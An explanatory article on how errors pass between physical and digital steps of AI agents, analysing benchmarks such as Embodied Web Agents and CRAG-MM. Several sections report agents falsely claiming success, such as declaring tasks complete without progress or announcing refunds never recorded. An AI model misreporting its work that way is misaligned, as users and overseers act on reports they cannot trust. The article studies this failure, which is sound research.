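# Error Propagation Between Physical and Digital Environments in Multi-Step AI Agents

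## How an error passes between the physical world and digital systems

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps. It observes its surroundings, chooses an action, and uses the result to choose the next one. Most agents today run on a large language model, which reads the observations (text, and often images) and picks each action. Many work only with digital systems such as websites, apps, files and device software. They may click through a page as a person would, or send commands through an API, a software interface meant for other programs. Others work on the physical side, moving a robot through a real building or a simulated body through a simulated one. Some newer agents do both within one task, such as finding a recipe online and then cooking it.

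Agents that work across physical and digital environments depend on handoffs, in which a result from one environment becomes an input to the other. If that result is wrong, the handoff can pass the error on. An error propagates when it causes later errors that would not otherwise have happened. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that compares computer use with robot use, explains that physical work makes such errors harder to notice and reverse. Software can give an agent structured information and direct feedback, while a robot sees only part of its surroundings and may get no clear sign of whether an action worked. An agent can cancel an order, but some physical actions, such as cracking an egg, can't be undone.

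### One misread street sign

In an invented example, a user asks a shopping robot to go to the nearest branch of a hardware chain, order a kettle on the chain's website for pickup at that branch, and report back. The robot stops outside the branch on 14th Street. A tree hides part of the street sign, and the robot reads it as 11th Street, where the chain has another branch. It then selects the 11th Street branch on the website and pays. The site accepts the order because the branch exists and the card is valid. The robot reports that the kettle is waiting at the nearest store, but it is at the 11th Street branch, three blocks away.

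Here the error passed from the physical world to a digital system when a misread sign became an entry in an order form. *Embodied Web Agents* (Hong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents simulated tasks with the same kind of link. In one type, an agent has to work out where it is by looking at street images and writing a Wikipedia query based on what it sees. If it misidentifies a building, it may get an accurate article about the wrong place.

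Errors also pass from digital systems to the physical world. Suppose the agent now asks a map website for the way home and enters 11th Street as its starting point. The directions are correct from 11th Street, but the robot is somewhere else. The agent can also make the first mistake while using the website. Hong and colleagues show a run in which the agent misunderstood a map site's directions and set off the wrong way.

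The remaining route is a loop. The agent's notes now contain the line "location: 11th Street", and later steps read those notes before interpreting anything new. If a sign for 14th Street comes into view, the agent may take it for the cross street, or never look at it because the notes already give a location. The order confirmation also appears to support 11th Street, but it only repeats what the agent entered. A similar loop could occur in the location-guessing tasks of Hong and colleagues, who mention the spread of errors across the physical and digital sides as a risk and call it "dual-domain hallucination". Their software stores each query with its results and feeds them to the step that judges whether the agent has seen enough, so one bad query could affect how long the agent keeps looking.

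### What a handoff loses

Suppose the agent's vision model assigned a 55% probability to "11th" and 45% to "14th". The order form has a list of branches but no field for uncertainty, so the website receives "11th Street", just as it would if the agent were certain.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that agent interfaces generally work this way. A search query, command or form field records the option the agent chose but not the alternatives, so a near-tie looks the same as a sure choice. They use "confidence laundering" to mean that a shaky guess looks reliable because it is now part of a complete, valid order. *LProp* (2026) describes the same loss and adds that the agent misses its chance to check the assumption. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a later step can still estimate the risk afresh. But that step has only the order to work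 from, which doesn't show that 14th Street was a candidate.

Azran and Keren (2026), in *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, measured how ignoring a vision model's uncertainty affects a robot's planning. In their example, a kitchen robot's vision model is 60% confident that the top shelf is clear and 95% confident that the bottom one is. The usual method treats both shelves as clear, so the robot may put the milk on the top shelf and knock down a jar it hadn't detected. Their alternative keeps a small set of the most likely states of the kitchen and looks for a plan that works in all of them, which favors the bottom shelf. On rendered scenes of stacked blocks, plans based on the single best guess reached the goal 16.7% of the time, compared with 32.6% for the alternative. On a grocery-moving task, the success rates were 70.7% and 80.0%.

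Keeping the doubt was not enough by itself. The method also used rules about which states are possible (an object can't be in two places at once). When Azran and Keren loosened those rules, success on the blocks fell by 16.2 points, slightly more than the method's whole gain of 15.9. Doubt about the street sign would likewise help only if the agent could act on it, for example by rolling on to the next corner and reading another sign before paying.

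A mistake can also become harder to recognize as it passes from one agent to the next. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 wrong figures in a chain of four agents that turned company filings into reports. Each agent saw only the previous one's text. In their example, a false cost of $71.2 billion becomes "an 8.3% increase" and then a sentence about cost pressures. A language model acting as auditor caught 72.0% of the planted errors at the first stage and 50.9% at the last. Automatic checks at every handoff left 16.2% of the errors in the final reports, while a single check at the end left 58.4%.

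That last comparison overstates the benefit of the early checks, because the final check could flag an error but not correct it, and all the checks compared figures with reference data. A robot on a street corner has no such data. Its closest substitute is to look at the sign again, which is most useful before the order goes through.

### Stalls and false completions

If the chain had had no branch on 11th Street, the agent might have searched the list without success, circled the block and used up its steps. This is a stall, in which the agent loops or runs out of steps without producing a result. The user would still have no kettle, but would know that the task had failed. In the original story, the agent declared the task done when it had not met the goal, which is a false completion. When the user acts on that report, the error passes to a person.

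An ordinary success rate counts both false reports and missing reports as failures. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, separated them by giving models household tasks in a simulator and requiring a final report, which software then compared with the true state of the house. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a false report in 69.9% of its runs. InternVL3.5-38B, an open model, ran out of steps without giving any report in 66.1%. In 201 of the 399 runs in which it reached the goal, it carried on until its steps ran out. These are older models, and newer ones may fail in different proportions.

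Some false completions don't come from a misread sign. Across ten models in the same study, between 65% and 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in digital work, where agents that had read less than a tenth of a set of files claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. A false completion alone is therefore weak evidence of error propagation, because the agent may just have a habit of claiming success.

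A missing report is ambiguous too. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of robot manipulation, four attempts that hit a limit before the agent reported had succeeded. The benchmark therefore counts missing reports separately from wrong ones.

It seems to matter whether anyone else can see the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines customer-service agents that falsely report success, for example by announcing a refund that the database never recorded. Such claims made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the state independently. Advani cautions that a single setting with such a check can't establish the cause of the difference. The chain's website doesn't provide this kind of check because it confirms that the order is valid but has no information about where the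 robot is standing, which a clerk at the counter could see.

Few tests directly examine how errors pass between the physical world and digital systems. Of the 64 benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' survey of computer and robot use, only three explicitly assess whether an agent verifies its results.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

If a task has *n* independent steps that each succeed with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the task, then the whole task succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. For 20 steps at 95% each, that is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

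*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue, optimistically, that small gains in reliability make much longer tasks possible. The chance of completing every step without an error drops below one half at step 14 when each step is 95% reliable, and at step 69 when each is 99% reliable.

Repairing errors can raise an agent's success rate as much as using a more reliable model. Suppose the agent makes an error on 5% of steps but catches and repairs 80% of those errors before the next step uses them. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.99, and all twenty steps succeed with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%.

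The estimate of 82% success on the twenty-step task assumes that every caught error is repaired, but often this doesn't happen. In Singh and Pawar's work on financial reports, the checks intervened 266 times. In 87 of those, they removed the false figure but the next agent failed to carry the correction through. If a third of the caught errors in the twenty-step task stayed unrepaired, success would fall to about 62%.

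The formula also counts stalls and false completions together as failures. Repair probably changes the proportion of each, because checks remove visibly wrong errors and those that remain are more likely to seem valid, like a correctly formed order for the wrong branch. An agent could fail much less often while a larger share of its failures went unnoticed.

### Why the steps are not independent

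The 36% figure depends heavily on the assumption that errors at different steps are independent. Suppose each of the twenty steps is right in 95% of runs. If the errors always fall in the same runs, 95% of runs succeed. If no two errors ever fall in the same run, every run contains exactly one error and none succeeds. Both cases have the same per-step reliability, so that number alone can't be used to distinguish them. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the related point that even accurate confidence estimates for each step provide little information about the whole run, because each step builds on the agent's own earlier outputs.

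Sinha and colleagues tested one way this happens. They had models keep a running total over many turns, then edited the history so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. The more wrong answers a model saw in its own past, the more mistakes it made at turn 100, and larger models were no less susceptible. Models that reason at length before answering didn't show the effect, even when the whole history was wrong. Many of today's leading agents reason this way, so the effect may matter less than it did.

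Better reasoning doesn't correct the error from the street sign, however. Sinha and colleagues score a step as correct if it updates the total correctly, even if the total was already wrong. By that standard, the shopping agent could get every step after the sign right and still send the kettle to the wrong store.

Wiping the agent's history reduced the effect in experiments on models without extended reasoning. However, *LEAD* (2026) reports that when every step runs in complete isolation, a local error becomes irreversible. For example, an agent that misreads a sign can't go back and question its reading if it keeps no record of the sign.

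Dependence can also make long tasks go better than the formula predicts. *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord published by Forethought, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute that a task would take a human. Ord dropped that hypothesis in February 2026, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found that the failure rate falls as a task goes on (Ord, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*). If an agent succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, a constant rate implies 25% success on two-hour tasks, while Hamilton's typical estimate implies about 35%. On six-minute tasks, the constant rate implies 93% success, while Hamilton's estimate implies 84%.

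This doesn't necessarily mean that agents repair their mistakes. The 2025 essay notes that a mix of people with different abilities would produce a slower decline even if each person failed at a constant rate. A mix of easy and hard tasks could have the same effect. The data also come from software and research work and don't include tasks that involve navigating streets.

For a task with two sides, the safer formula makes no assumption of independence:

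P(both sides succeed) = P(digital) × P(physical given digital)

The last term is the chance that the physical part succeeds in runs where the digital part did. In the shopping tasks of Hong and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini completed the web part in 39.35% of runs, the physical part in 34.26% and both in 25.46%. If the two parts were independent, both would succeed in about 13% of runs. The physical part succeeded in about 65% of the runs in which the web part succeeded (25.46/39.35), but in only about 15% of the runs in which the web part failed.

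That gap could arise because web errors send agents to the wrong place, or because some tasks are easier on both the physical and digital sides. Success rates alone can't distinguish these explanations. Researchers can test them with error injection, which involves planting a known mistake in one run and comparing it with a matched run without the mistake.

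## Cooking, shopping and navigation with web pages: the Embodied Web Agents benchmark

GPT-4o-mini's shopping runs come from Embodied Web Agents, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring) that Hong and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, released in June 2025. Each task requires using both a website and a simulated physical place. From the agents' failures, they concluded that the critical bottleneck lies where the web and physical parts of a task meet. If so, a better web agent and a better robot controller would not be enough to make a reliable combined agent. The published numbers support this conclusion less than the headline figure suggests.

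### Kitchens, streets and websites

The indoor tasks take place in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms where an agent can pick up, slice and cook things. The outdoor tasks use Google Street View images of New York, Boston, Philadelphia and Pittsburgh. *Supplementary Material for EMBODIED WEB AGENTS* (Hong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes each city as a network of points. Each point has photographs facing north, east, south and west, and the agent walks by choosing a neighboring point. The digital side consists of working websites, including a recipe site, a shop, a map service and Wikipedia. These websites don't connect to real-world systems, so a wrong order spends no real money.

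The benchmark has 1,523 tasks: 911 in cooking, 216 in shopping, 144 in navigation, 110 in travel and 142 in geolocation, which requires the agent to work out where it is. Cooking makes up about 60% of the tasks, so an average over the whole set mostly reflects cooking.

In a typical cooking task, the agent has to make an apple and tomato sandwich using a simple recipe that includes bread. It first has to find a matching recipe online. Then, in the kitchen, it has to slice the apple, put it on the bread, add tomato and serve the result on a plate. Software checks whether the objects end up in the right state. In the per-task results that Hong and colleagues released, GPT-4o failed both the web and kitchen parts of this task.

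For the outdoor tasks, a language model proposed landmarks and described each without naming it, for example as an Art Deco skyscraper that was once the world's tallest building. It then wrote matching subtasks for the web and the street, and people checked them. In a successful travel run, the agent reads directions on the map site, walks to the landmark and looks it up on Wikipedia. Shopping tasks also include a purchase. In the successful example, the agent gets directions to a store, walks there and picks the right product on the shop's website.

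The agent acts in one environment at a time, web or physical, and moves between them with the action `switch_environment`. It has to decide for itself when to switch. After reading a recipe, for example, it must choose to enter the kitchen, and if it forgets a step, it must choose to return to the recipe. It can therefore fail by switching at the wrong time or not at all, which can't happen in an ordinary web or robot test.

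Hong and colleagues report four scores:

- Overall accuracy is the share of tasks in which the agent completes both sides.
- Web-only accuracy is the share in which it completes the web part, whatever happens on the other side.
- Embodied-only accuracy is the same for the physical part.
- Completion rate gives partial credit for the steps that the agent finishes.

An agent can therefore have a high completion rate but low overall accuracy. None of the four scores distinguishes an agent that gives up from one that serves the wrong dish and reports the task as complete.

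### How the models did

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, completed 34.7% of the navigation tasks and 25.5% of the shopping tasks. The larger GPT-4o completed 6.4% of the cooking tasks in the version that describes the kitchen in text. Humans did far better. These results are for models available in early 2025. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger, so the results are more useful for studying how failures are connected than for judging what agents can do today.

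Ordinary mistakes accumulating over many steps could produce a cooking score this low, even without any special difficulty in combining the physical and digital sides. One of the recipes, an apple and egg breakfast bowl, has ten steps. An agent that got each step right 80% of the time and couldn't repair mistakes would finish such a recipe in about 11% of runs (0.8^10), even if it were given the recipe. Overall accuracy also requires completing the web part.

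### Do the two sides fail together?

Suppose an agent gets the web part right in half of its runs and the street part right in half. If the two are independent, it gets both right in a quarter of runs. That share can rise as high as one half if the failures tend to occur in the same runs, or fall as low as zero if they tend to occur in different ones. Multiplying web-only accuracy by embodied-only accuracy therefore gives the overall accuracy expected under independence, and a clearly higher observed accuracy suggests that the failures cluster in the same runs.

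| Tasks | Model | Overall accuracy if independent | Overall accuracy observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 34.7% |
| Cooking (text version) | GPT-4o | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| Shopping | GPT-4o-mini | 13.5% | 25.5% |

In navigation, success in the web part and success in the physical part look almost unrelated. The agent reached its destination in 50 of the 100 runs where the web part succeeded, and in 20 of the 44 (45%) where it failed. In shopping, both parts succeeded in 55 of 216 runs, far more than the 29 or so expected if the two outcomes were independent. Chance would usually move that count by three or four.

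The cooking results resemble those for navigation. The per-task results Hong and colleagues released for GPT-4o cover 876 cooking tasks, with an average score of 33.9% across the web and kitchen parts. The product of the two scores is 6.0%, so they must be about 57% and 10%. The lower score is almost certainly for the kitchen, where every object has to end up in the right state. If so, GPT-4o finished the kitchen work in roughly 11% of the runs where it had succeeded on the web and in nearly the same share of the runs where it hadn't.

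These figures don't refute the bottleneck claim, even though overall accuracy is no lower than the product of the two part scores in any of the three categories. We might expect it to be lower if agents could handle each side but failed when they had to combine them. But both part scores come from the combined task. An agent that gets stuck on a website and never enters the kitchen fails the kitchen part, which lowers embodied-only accuracy and therefore the product. The part scores thus already include any penalty for combining the sides. To isolate that penalty, researchers would need to measure how often the same agent succeeds at the kitchen part when it has the correct recipe from the start. This is a form of oracle substitution, which replaces one component with a version that is always right.

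### Why shopping failures might cluster

For a real shopping robot, the kind of error propagation that matters most is a web error that sends it to the wrong store, but the benchmark's design makes this a less likely cause of the clustering here.

Many navigation runs succeeded after the web part had failed, possibly because the agent had a second source of information that a website error doesn't corrupt. According to Hong and colleagues, the agent receives the identifier of its target along with a list of turns and distances. Each identifier is a latitude and longitude, and the agent also sees the identifiers of neighboring points, so it could get closer by comparing coordinates even if its directions were wrong. A robot that had copied down the wrong address would not have this help. The directions still matter in some runs, such as the one where the agent misread the map site and set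 off the wrong way.

Differences in difficulty between tasks could account for the whole gap. Suppose 40% of shopping tasks are easy, with an 85% chance of success on the web part and 74% on the street part, while the other 60% are hard, with chances of 9% and 8%. Suppose also that within each group, success on one part is independent of success on the other, so no errors carry over. The agent would still complete the web part in about 39% of tasks, the street part in about 34% and both in about 26%, almost exactly the observed rates. Nobody has shown that the tasks split this way, but the totals alone can't rule it out.

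A run can also end too early. In the successful shopping run, the agent needed the map first, then the street, then the shop. An agent that gets stuck halfway never reaches the later stages, so it fails them without making any mistake there. In one failed run, the agent tried to type into an element of the shop's page that it should have clicked. An error like that early in a task can make the rest of the task fail too. One error then causes another failure, but no false information passes between the physical and digital environments, and the user gets no result instead of a wrong one.

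Near-independence doesn't prove that errors never cross over, either. They could cross over in some navigation runs while something else cancels out their effect on the total scores. For instance, an agent that spends many steps studying the map might get better directions but have fewer steps left for walking.

The released cooking results would allow a somewhat sharper check, because many tasks reuse the same recipe with different search conditions. For example, one Fresh Apple Salad task requires egg, another requires potato, and a third asks for a non-vegetarian dish that needs a stove burner, but the kitchen steps are identical in all three. GPT-4o failed both parts of the first two tasks and passed one part of the third. Comparing kitchen success after right and wrong web results for the same recipe would remove much of the difference in difficulty. The comparison would still not show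 which error came first, or whether the agent would have done better in the kitchen with the right web result.

### What "cross-domain" covers

The case for an integration bottleneck rests mainly on an analysis of GPT-4o's failures in cooking. Hong and colleagues attribute 66.6% of them to cross-domain errors, 14.6% to embodied errors and 8.0% to web errors. By this count, integration problems seem to cause more than four times as many failures as poor physical skill.

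Most cross-domain failures are stalls, in which the agent either repeats itself in one environment or keeps switching between the two without doing anything useful. Mismatches between the instruction and the action account for 11.8% of failures, for example when the agent slices lettuce instead of the apple in the recipe. If only these mismatches counted as integration errors, integration errors would be less common than embodied errors and only somewhat more common than web errors.

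The broader count is defensible because an agent stuck in the kitchen could often help itself by going back to the recipe, and not doing so is a failure to use the physical and digital environments together. But agents also get stuck in tests without websites, such as the household simulations of Chen, Fang and colleagues, so some of GPT-4o's loops in the kitchen may have had nothing to do with the web.

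The failed cooking run in the supplement by Hong and colleagues shows how hard these cases are to classify. The recipe called for sliced apple and bread, but the agent also tried to crack an egg. When that didn't work, it began to take random actions in the kitchen and never returned to the website. The run could accurately be called a mismatch because the agent departed from the recipe, an embodied error because the attempt to crack the egg failed, or a loop because that is how the run ended. A tally that gives each run one label leaves out part of what happened, and a tally based on how runs end will tend to find many loops.

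Even the mismatches aren't quite errors that carry over from one environment to the other. When the agent slices lettuce, the recipe it found may be correct, and the agent makes the mistake in turning the instruction into an action. If the agent faithfully followed a wrong recipe, the error would carry over from the web page to the kitchen. It would probably be harder to notice, because every action would match the instructions.

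The percentages also have gaps. The listed kinds of cross-domain error add up to 65.3%, not the stated 66.6%. For embodied errors, the parts add up to 9.7% against a stated 14.6%, and for web errors, to 7.4% against 8.0%. The three stated totals add up to 89.2%, which leaves 10.8% of the failures without a category. Cross-domain errors would remain the largest group however the missing failures were assigned. But the gaps matter for smaller comparisons, such as whether mismatches are really less common than embodied errors, because a third of the embodied total has no breakdown.

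### WorldMind and the kitchen

One way to find a bottleneck is to improve one part of the agent and measure how much the whole agent improves. Ren, Yao and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* with WorldMind, a method that targets plans that sound sensible but can't work physically, such as slicing something without holding a knife.

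Before each action, an agent using WorldMind writes down what it expects to happen. After the action, a language model summarizes what happened, checks whether the prediction was wrong, and writes a rule if it was. For example, an agent that tries to put an object on a counter from across the room gets the rule that it must walk to the counter first. When a run succeeds, the model also writes a short general plan based on it. In later tasks, the agent retrieves the two stored notes that seem most relevant, while the underlying model stays the same.

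Ren and colleagues tried this on 112 of the cooking tasks from Embodied Web Agents:

| Model | Overall accuracy without WorldMind | With WorldMind | Completion rate without WorldMind | With WorldMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9.82% | 20.54% | 17.02% | 39.99% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.61% | 24.11% | 21.88% | 41.50% |

GPT-3.5-turbo went from 11 to 23 successes on whole tasks, and GPT-4.1-mini went from 13 to 27. Both roughly doubled, though the numbers are small. The starting scores can't be compared with the earlier 6.4%. GPT-3.5-turbo is older and weaker than GPT-4o, yet it did better here without any help, so the sample of tasks or the setup must have been easier.

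Execution errors in the cooking tasks also fell. If lessons about how a kitchen works can double overall accuracy, weak physical skills were holding these agents back a good deal, which fits poorly with the idea that integration was the main problem. Ren and colleagues suggest a slightly different explanation, that an agent making fewer execution errors gets through the transition between environments without stopping too early. Both could be true, because an agent that doesn't get stuck handling an egg has less need to go back to the website to recover.

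It isn't clear how much of the gain on the cooking tasks came from better physical skills, because WorldMind adds two kinds of notes at once. Its rules concern physical actions, but its general plans come from whole successful runs and might include advice on when to switch between the physical and web environments. Ren and colleagues tested the rules and plans separately only in household simulators without websites. In one of them, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 41.2% of tasks with no notes, 46.4% with rules alone, 48.8% with plans alone and 49.2% with both, so plans alone gave most of the improvement. For GPT-3.5-turbo, rules alone slightly worsened performance.

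Reducing one kind of error also changed how the remaining runs failed. In another simulator, WorldMind cut GPT-3.5-turbo's failures from invalid actions from 105 to 67, while failures from running out of steps rose from 4 to 30. Ren and colleagues describe this as progress, since agents that avoid a fatal mistake explore for longer. But a count of final failures can mislead. Someone who saw only the runs with WorldMind might conclude that timeouts were a major problem in their own right, when many of those runs might have ended with an invalid action without it.

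Stored notes can also spread errors, because a wrong lesson from one task can cause mistakes in many later ones. When Ren and colleagues replaced 20% of the notes with plausible but wrong rules, the partial-credit score on one set of household tasks fell from 63.0% to 46.7%, below the 55.3% that the same model scored with no stored notes. WorldMind's checks also depend on the simulator, which tells the agent what happened after each action. A robot in a real kitchen would have to work that out from its cameras, and misperception was the most common problem in the ten failed runs that Ren and colleagues inspected by hand.

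### A named risk without a score

Hong and colleagues respond to the risk of "dual-domain hallucination" by writing that their evaluation can identify cross-domain errors. Someone can do this by reading through a failed run and labeling it, but the benchmark has no score for dual-domain hallucination, and the available scores can't be used to measure it.

An agent that finds the wrong recipe and cooks it perfectly fails the web part of the task, and probably the kitchen part too, because the objects end up in the wrong state. An agent that can't use the recipe site and then wanders around the kitchen also fails both parts. Only the first agent has carried a false belief from the web to the kitchen, and only the first would serve a finished dish to someone who had asked for something else, perhaps because of an allergy.

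To tell these agents apart, a benchmark would need to record what the agent took from the website, whether it was correct, and whether the agent's later actions relied on it. It would also need to compare the agent's final report with the true state of the kitchen. The closest published measure is the 11.8% of failures with mismatched actions, but it covers agents that depart from the recipe, and an agent with the wrong recipe does the most damage when it follows that recipe.

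## Misidentified places and objects as the basis of web searches

An agent can also err before it opens any website, by misidentifying what its camera shows. *CRAG-MM-Diagnostics* (Oh, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-5, which had image search and web search available. The photo showed the flag of Missouri, which the state adopted in 1913, and the question was when "this flag" was created. GPT-5 replied that it looked like the French flag and that France adopted the modern tricolor on February 15, 1794.

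A wrong identification can become a false answer in four steps:

1. The agent turns the picture into a name, such as "French flag".
2. It puts the name into a search query and leaves the picture out.
3. The search returns accurate pages about the thing named.
4. The agent gives a fact from those pages as the answer to a question about the picture.

Further searches using the same name make the answer look better supported. Ten encyclopedias would give the same date for France's adoption of its flag whatever flag was in the photo, so their agreement is no evidence that the agent identified the flag correctly. In an example from *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026), the question was about the songwriter Ben Peters, but the agent started from a generic picture about songwriting and found consistent evidence about Taylor Swift's induction into the Songwriters Hall of Fame.

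The first identification also limits what the agent looks for. In one failed run in *VisSearch-Bench* (2026), a test of long visual searches, an agent misidentified a motorcycle and then searched only within the wrong category. Another agent retrieved the right candidate for an unfamiliar device but gave the wrong answer because it kept its first interpretation of the device's parts.

GPT-5's reply about the flag included the wrong name, so a user looking at the flag could notice the mistake. But when Oh and colleagues' system was asked how many generations of a car there had been, it answered only "Five". The car was a Nissan Armada, which has had three. Nobody can tell from that answer whether the system misidentified the car or identified it correctly and got the number of generations wrong.

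### Guessing a location from street images

In the geolocation task of Embodied Web Agents, the identification is itself the goal. Hong and colleagues took 142 locations from an existing dataset and checked that each had enough visual clues for a guess. The agent starts with the four street images from one point and then works in a cycle:

1. It writes a query for Wikipedia based on a clue, such as "List of countries that drive on the left".
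2. It reads the result.
3. It rates its confidence as high, medium or low.
4. If it isn't confident enough, it moves to a neighboring viewpoint and looks again. Otherwise, it gives coordinates and names a continent, country, city and street.

Hong and colleagues compared this agent with the same models guessing from a single image:

| Model | Country, one image | Country, full cycle | City, one image | City, full cycle | Street, one image | Street, full cycle |
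|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.7% | 90.8% | 73.2% | 85.2% | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.9% | 94.4% | 78.2% | 85.2% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 58.5% | 69.0% | 45.1% | 49.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| InternVL2.5 | 62.7% | 77.3% | 52.1% | 57.4% | 1.4% | 2.1% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the full cycle raised the number of correct cities from 104 to 121 and the number of correct streets from two to five. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from Wikipedia, because the full cycle also provided at least four images, often from several viewpoints, instead of a single image facing north. The published comparison doesn't include an agent with the extra images but no web access, which would show how much the searches added.

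The street scores matter more for a robot that has to place an order or ask for directions. In 116 of 142 runs, GPT-4o-mini had the right city but the wrong street. Agents could move only to viewpoints next to the starting point, so many may never have seen a street sign, but they still had to name a street. The instructions for Qwen-VL-Plus also banned words such as "possibly" and "likely" and told the model to make its best guess if unsure, so a guessed street looks as certain as a well-supported city.

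### Confidence as a signal to stop

Hong and colleagues note that writing a query often helped the agent reason more confidently, even when the search results were noisy or uninformative. They suggest that writing one may be a form of self-supervision.

This is plausible, because to write a query about road signs, an agent has to pick out the signs and decide what they might reveal, which could improve its guess before it reads any results. If so, its accuracy should rise along with its confidence. Hong and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for runs with useful and useless results, so the remark shows only that confidence rose.

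A rule that stops the search when confidence is high is unreliable if uninformative results raise the agent's confidence. A result is uninformative if it would have been about as likely had the guess been wrong, so reading it shouldn't change the agent's confidence. If each query instead raises confidence by one level, from low to medium and from medium to high, whatever comes back, the agent will stop after two queries everywhere, including places where it has learned nothing.

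The wording of the confidence prompt may add to this. The prompt has the agent list its reasons in a set format, which includes a line for a "clarification or confirmation from a web search result" but none for a result that conflicts with the guess.

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, measured a similar effect in text questions. They compared the confidence a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, stated on questions it got wrong under all three conditions they tested. On one set of general-knowledge questions, its average confidence in these wrong answers was 0.88 without tools, 0.90 with web search, and 0.95 after training to use search. On mathematics problems, confidence in wrong answers fell with a tool for running code, for example from 0.97 to 0.87 on one competition set. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since code produces a definite result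 that can expose a mistake, while a search returns plausible text whether or not the agent is right.

A search on the wrong landmark fits this pattern, because a Wikipedia search doesn't check whether the landmark is the one in the picture. *MTA-Agent* (2026), an agent for image-based research, still uses this design, outputting a confidence score and a decision on whether to stop at each of up to six steps. Moving to another viewpoint is a better check than searching for the same name again, because a new view can contradict the guess.

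### Questions asked through smart glasses

People wearing smart glasses can ask about what is in front of them, such as the price of a sofa or the history of a building. *CRAG-MM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark from Meta built around such questions. It has about 6,500 single questions and 2,000 longer conversations, with 7,943 images. Of these images, 6,248 are first-person photos meant to resemble those from wearable devices, some deliberately dark, blurred, cut off, blocked or tilted.

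Systems can use two search tools. One takes an image and returns similar images with facts about what they show, and the other takes text and returns web pages. The image collection deliberately includes images that look like the photo in the question but show something else.

The image search is weaker than the web search. Its collection covers 93% of the things the questions ask about, but searching with the whole photo finds the right one only 52% of the time. Cropping the photo by hand raises that to 58%. Wang and colleagues estimate that the top 50 web results contain the needed fact for 89% of questions.

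A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1, and an admission that the system doesn't know scores 0. The average, which Wang and colleagues call truthfulness, equals the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. If a system has probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

so it should answer only when *p* is above one half. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, a guess never costs anything.

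Without search, GPT-5 Mini answered 37.4% of the single questions correctly and 19.0% wrongly, for a truthfulness of 18.4%. Image search raised its truthfulness to 22.5%, and adding web search raised it to 31.5%. With both tools, it still answered 17.2% of questions wrongly.

### Supplying the correct name

These totals don't show how many wrong answers began with a misidentified object. Oh and colleagues tested this on 1,149 questions from CRAG-MM by replacing each photo with the object's correct name, a method called oracle substitution. For example, "Is this sold in South America?" became a question about the Lexus GX 470. When they asked GPT-5 to name the objects, it was wrong about 40% of the time.

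| Model | Photo and original question | Correct name supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no search | 48.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5, web search | 56.7% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, no search | 26.2% | 34.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, web search | 31.0% | 57.2% |

Web search improved accuracy more when the model had the correct name. It added 7.8 points to GPT-5's accuracy without the name and 13.7 with it. For Qwen, it added 4.8 points without the name and 22.5 with it. But the searches without the name often used the user's own words, such as "this car", so much of the gap reflects queries that contained no name rather than a wrong one.

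A better comparison is Oh and colleagues' fuller system, which searches with the image first and uses the results in the text search. Even with the right part of the photo marked by hand, GPT-5 reached 62.2% and Qwen 36.1%. Supplying the name would therefore remove roughly 29% of GPT-5's remaining errors and 33% of Qwen's. Some of that gain may come from clarifying which object the user meant, since "this car" could refer to many cars in a photo of a parking lot.

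Oh and colleagues conclude that finding and using knowledge is the main bottleneck, and the results support this conclusion. GPT-5 got more than a quarter of the questions wrong even with the correct name and web search. In one case, the model recognized the Toyota brand but gave the wrong birth date for the founder.

They also classified 200 failures of the fuller system by hand. Misidentification accounted for 25% of GPT-5's failures and 55% of Qwen's. Supplying the correct name would remove only 33% of Qwen's failures, probably because many of the misidentified questions would have failed anyway at the next step. They couldn't assign 41% of GPT-5's failures to any one stage, often because the answer was as short as "Five", so the true share caused by misidentification could be much higher than 25%.

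The balance of errors differs in other tasks. *DeepImageSearch* (2026), in which agents search a person's photo history for pictures, attributes 36–50% of failures to breakdowns in reasoning after the agent had found the right context. Failure to tell similar things apart was the second most common cause.

If the name is wrong or missing, searching can make a model less accurate than not searching. *SUPERGLASSES* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,422 photos taken with commercial smart glasses. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 32.8% of questions correctly without search, but only 19.5% with a basic image search and 16.4% with a basic text search. When Jiang and colleagues added tools to pick out the relevant object and split up complex questions, accuracy was 32.0% with compulsory search and 44.1% when the system could choose whether to search. The basic searches had several faults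 besides misidentification, so wrong names can't explain the whole drop.

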